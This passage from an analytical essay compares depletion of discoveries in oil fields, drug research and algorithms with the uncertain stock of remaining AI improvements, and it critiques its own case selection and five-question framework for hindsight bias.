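The size of the stock is also far more uncertain in AI than in oil. Geologists can map a basin and estimate how many fields of each size remain, as Drew and colleagues did near Denver, though Hubbert's forecast shows how badly an estimate for a whole country can fail. Nobody has even a rough estimate of how many improvements to AI remain or how large they are. Large ones may remain, or the recent ones may have been most of what was possible.

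### Could the choice of cases explain the result?

Anyone who compares a handful of searches can pick examples that suit a conclusion. A sceptic could add British trawling and leave out the Gulf. Eroom's law is famous because drug research did so badly, and Moore's law because chips did so well. The evidence is also biased towards depletion, because fields with long records and a simple measure of output tend to be old ones, where researchers have had time to use up the easy discoveries.

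The five questions have a similar weakness, because it is easy to choose questions that fit once the outcomes are known. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 patterns of answers, so eight searches could each get a different pattern, and almost any set of outcomes would then look explained. The searches also aren't fully independent, because better computers improved seismic surveys and drug screening and made modern AI possible.

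Comparisons within a single search are more convincing, because much else stays the same. In Illinois oil, the Gulf of Mexico and matrix multiplication, results improved sharply after new tools or a new approach arrived. These cases show that a search can speed up again after one part of it is depleted, but they don't show how often this happens, because anyone looking for reversals will find some.

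Results are more mixed in the broader survey of algorithms that Forethought cites, where some families improved very quickly and many hardly at all. A fairer test of the five questions would be to answer them for each family without looking at its record, then check whether the answers predict which families improved.
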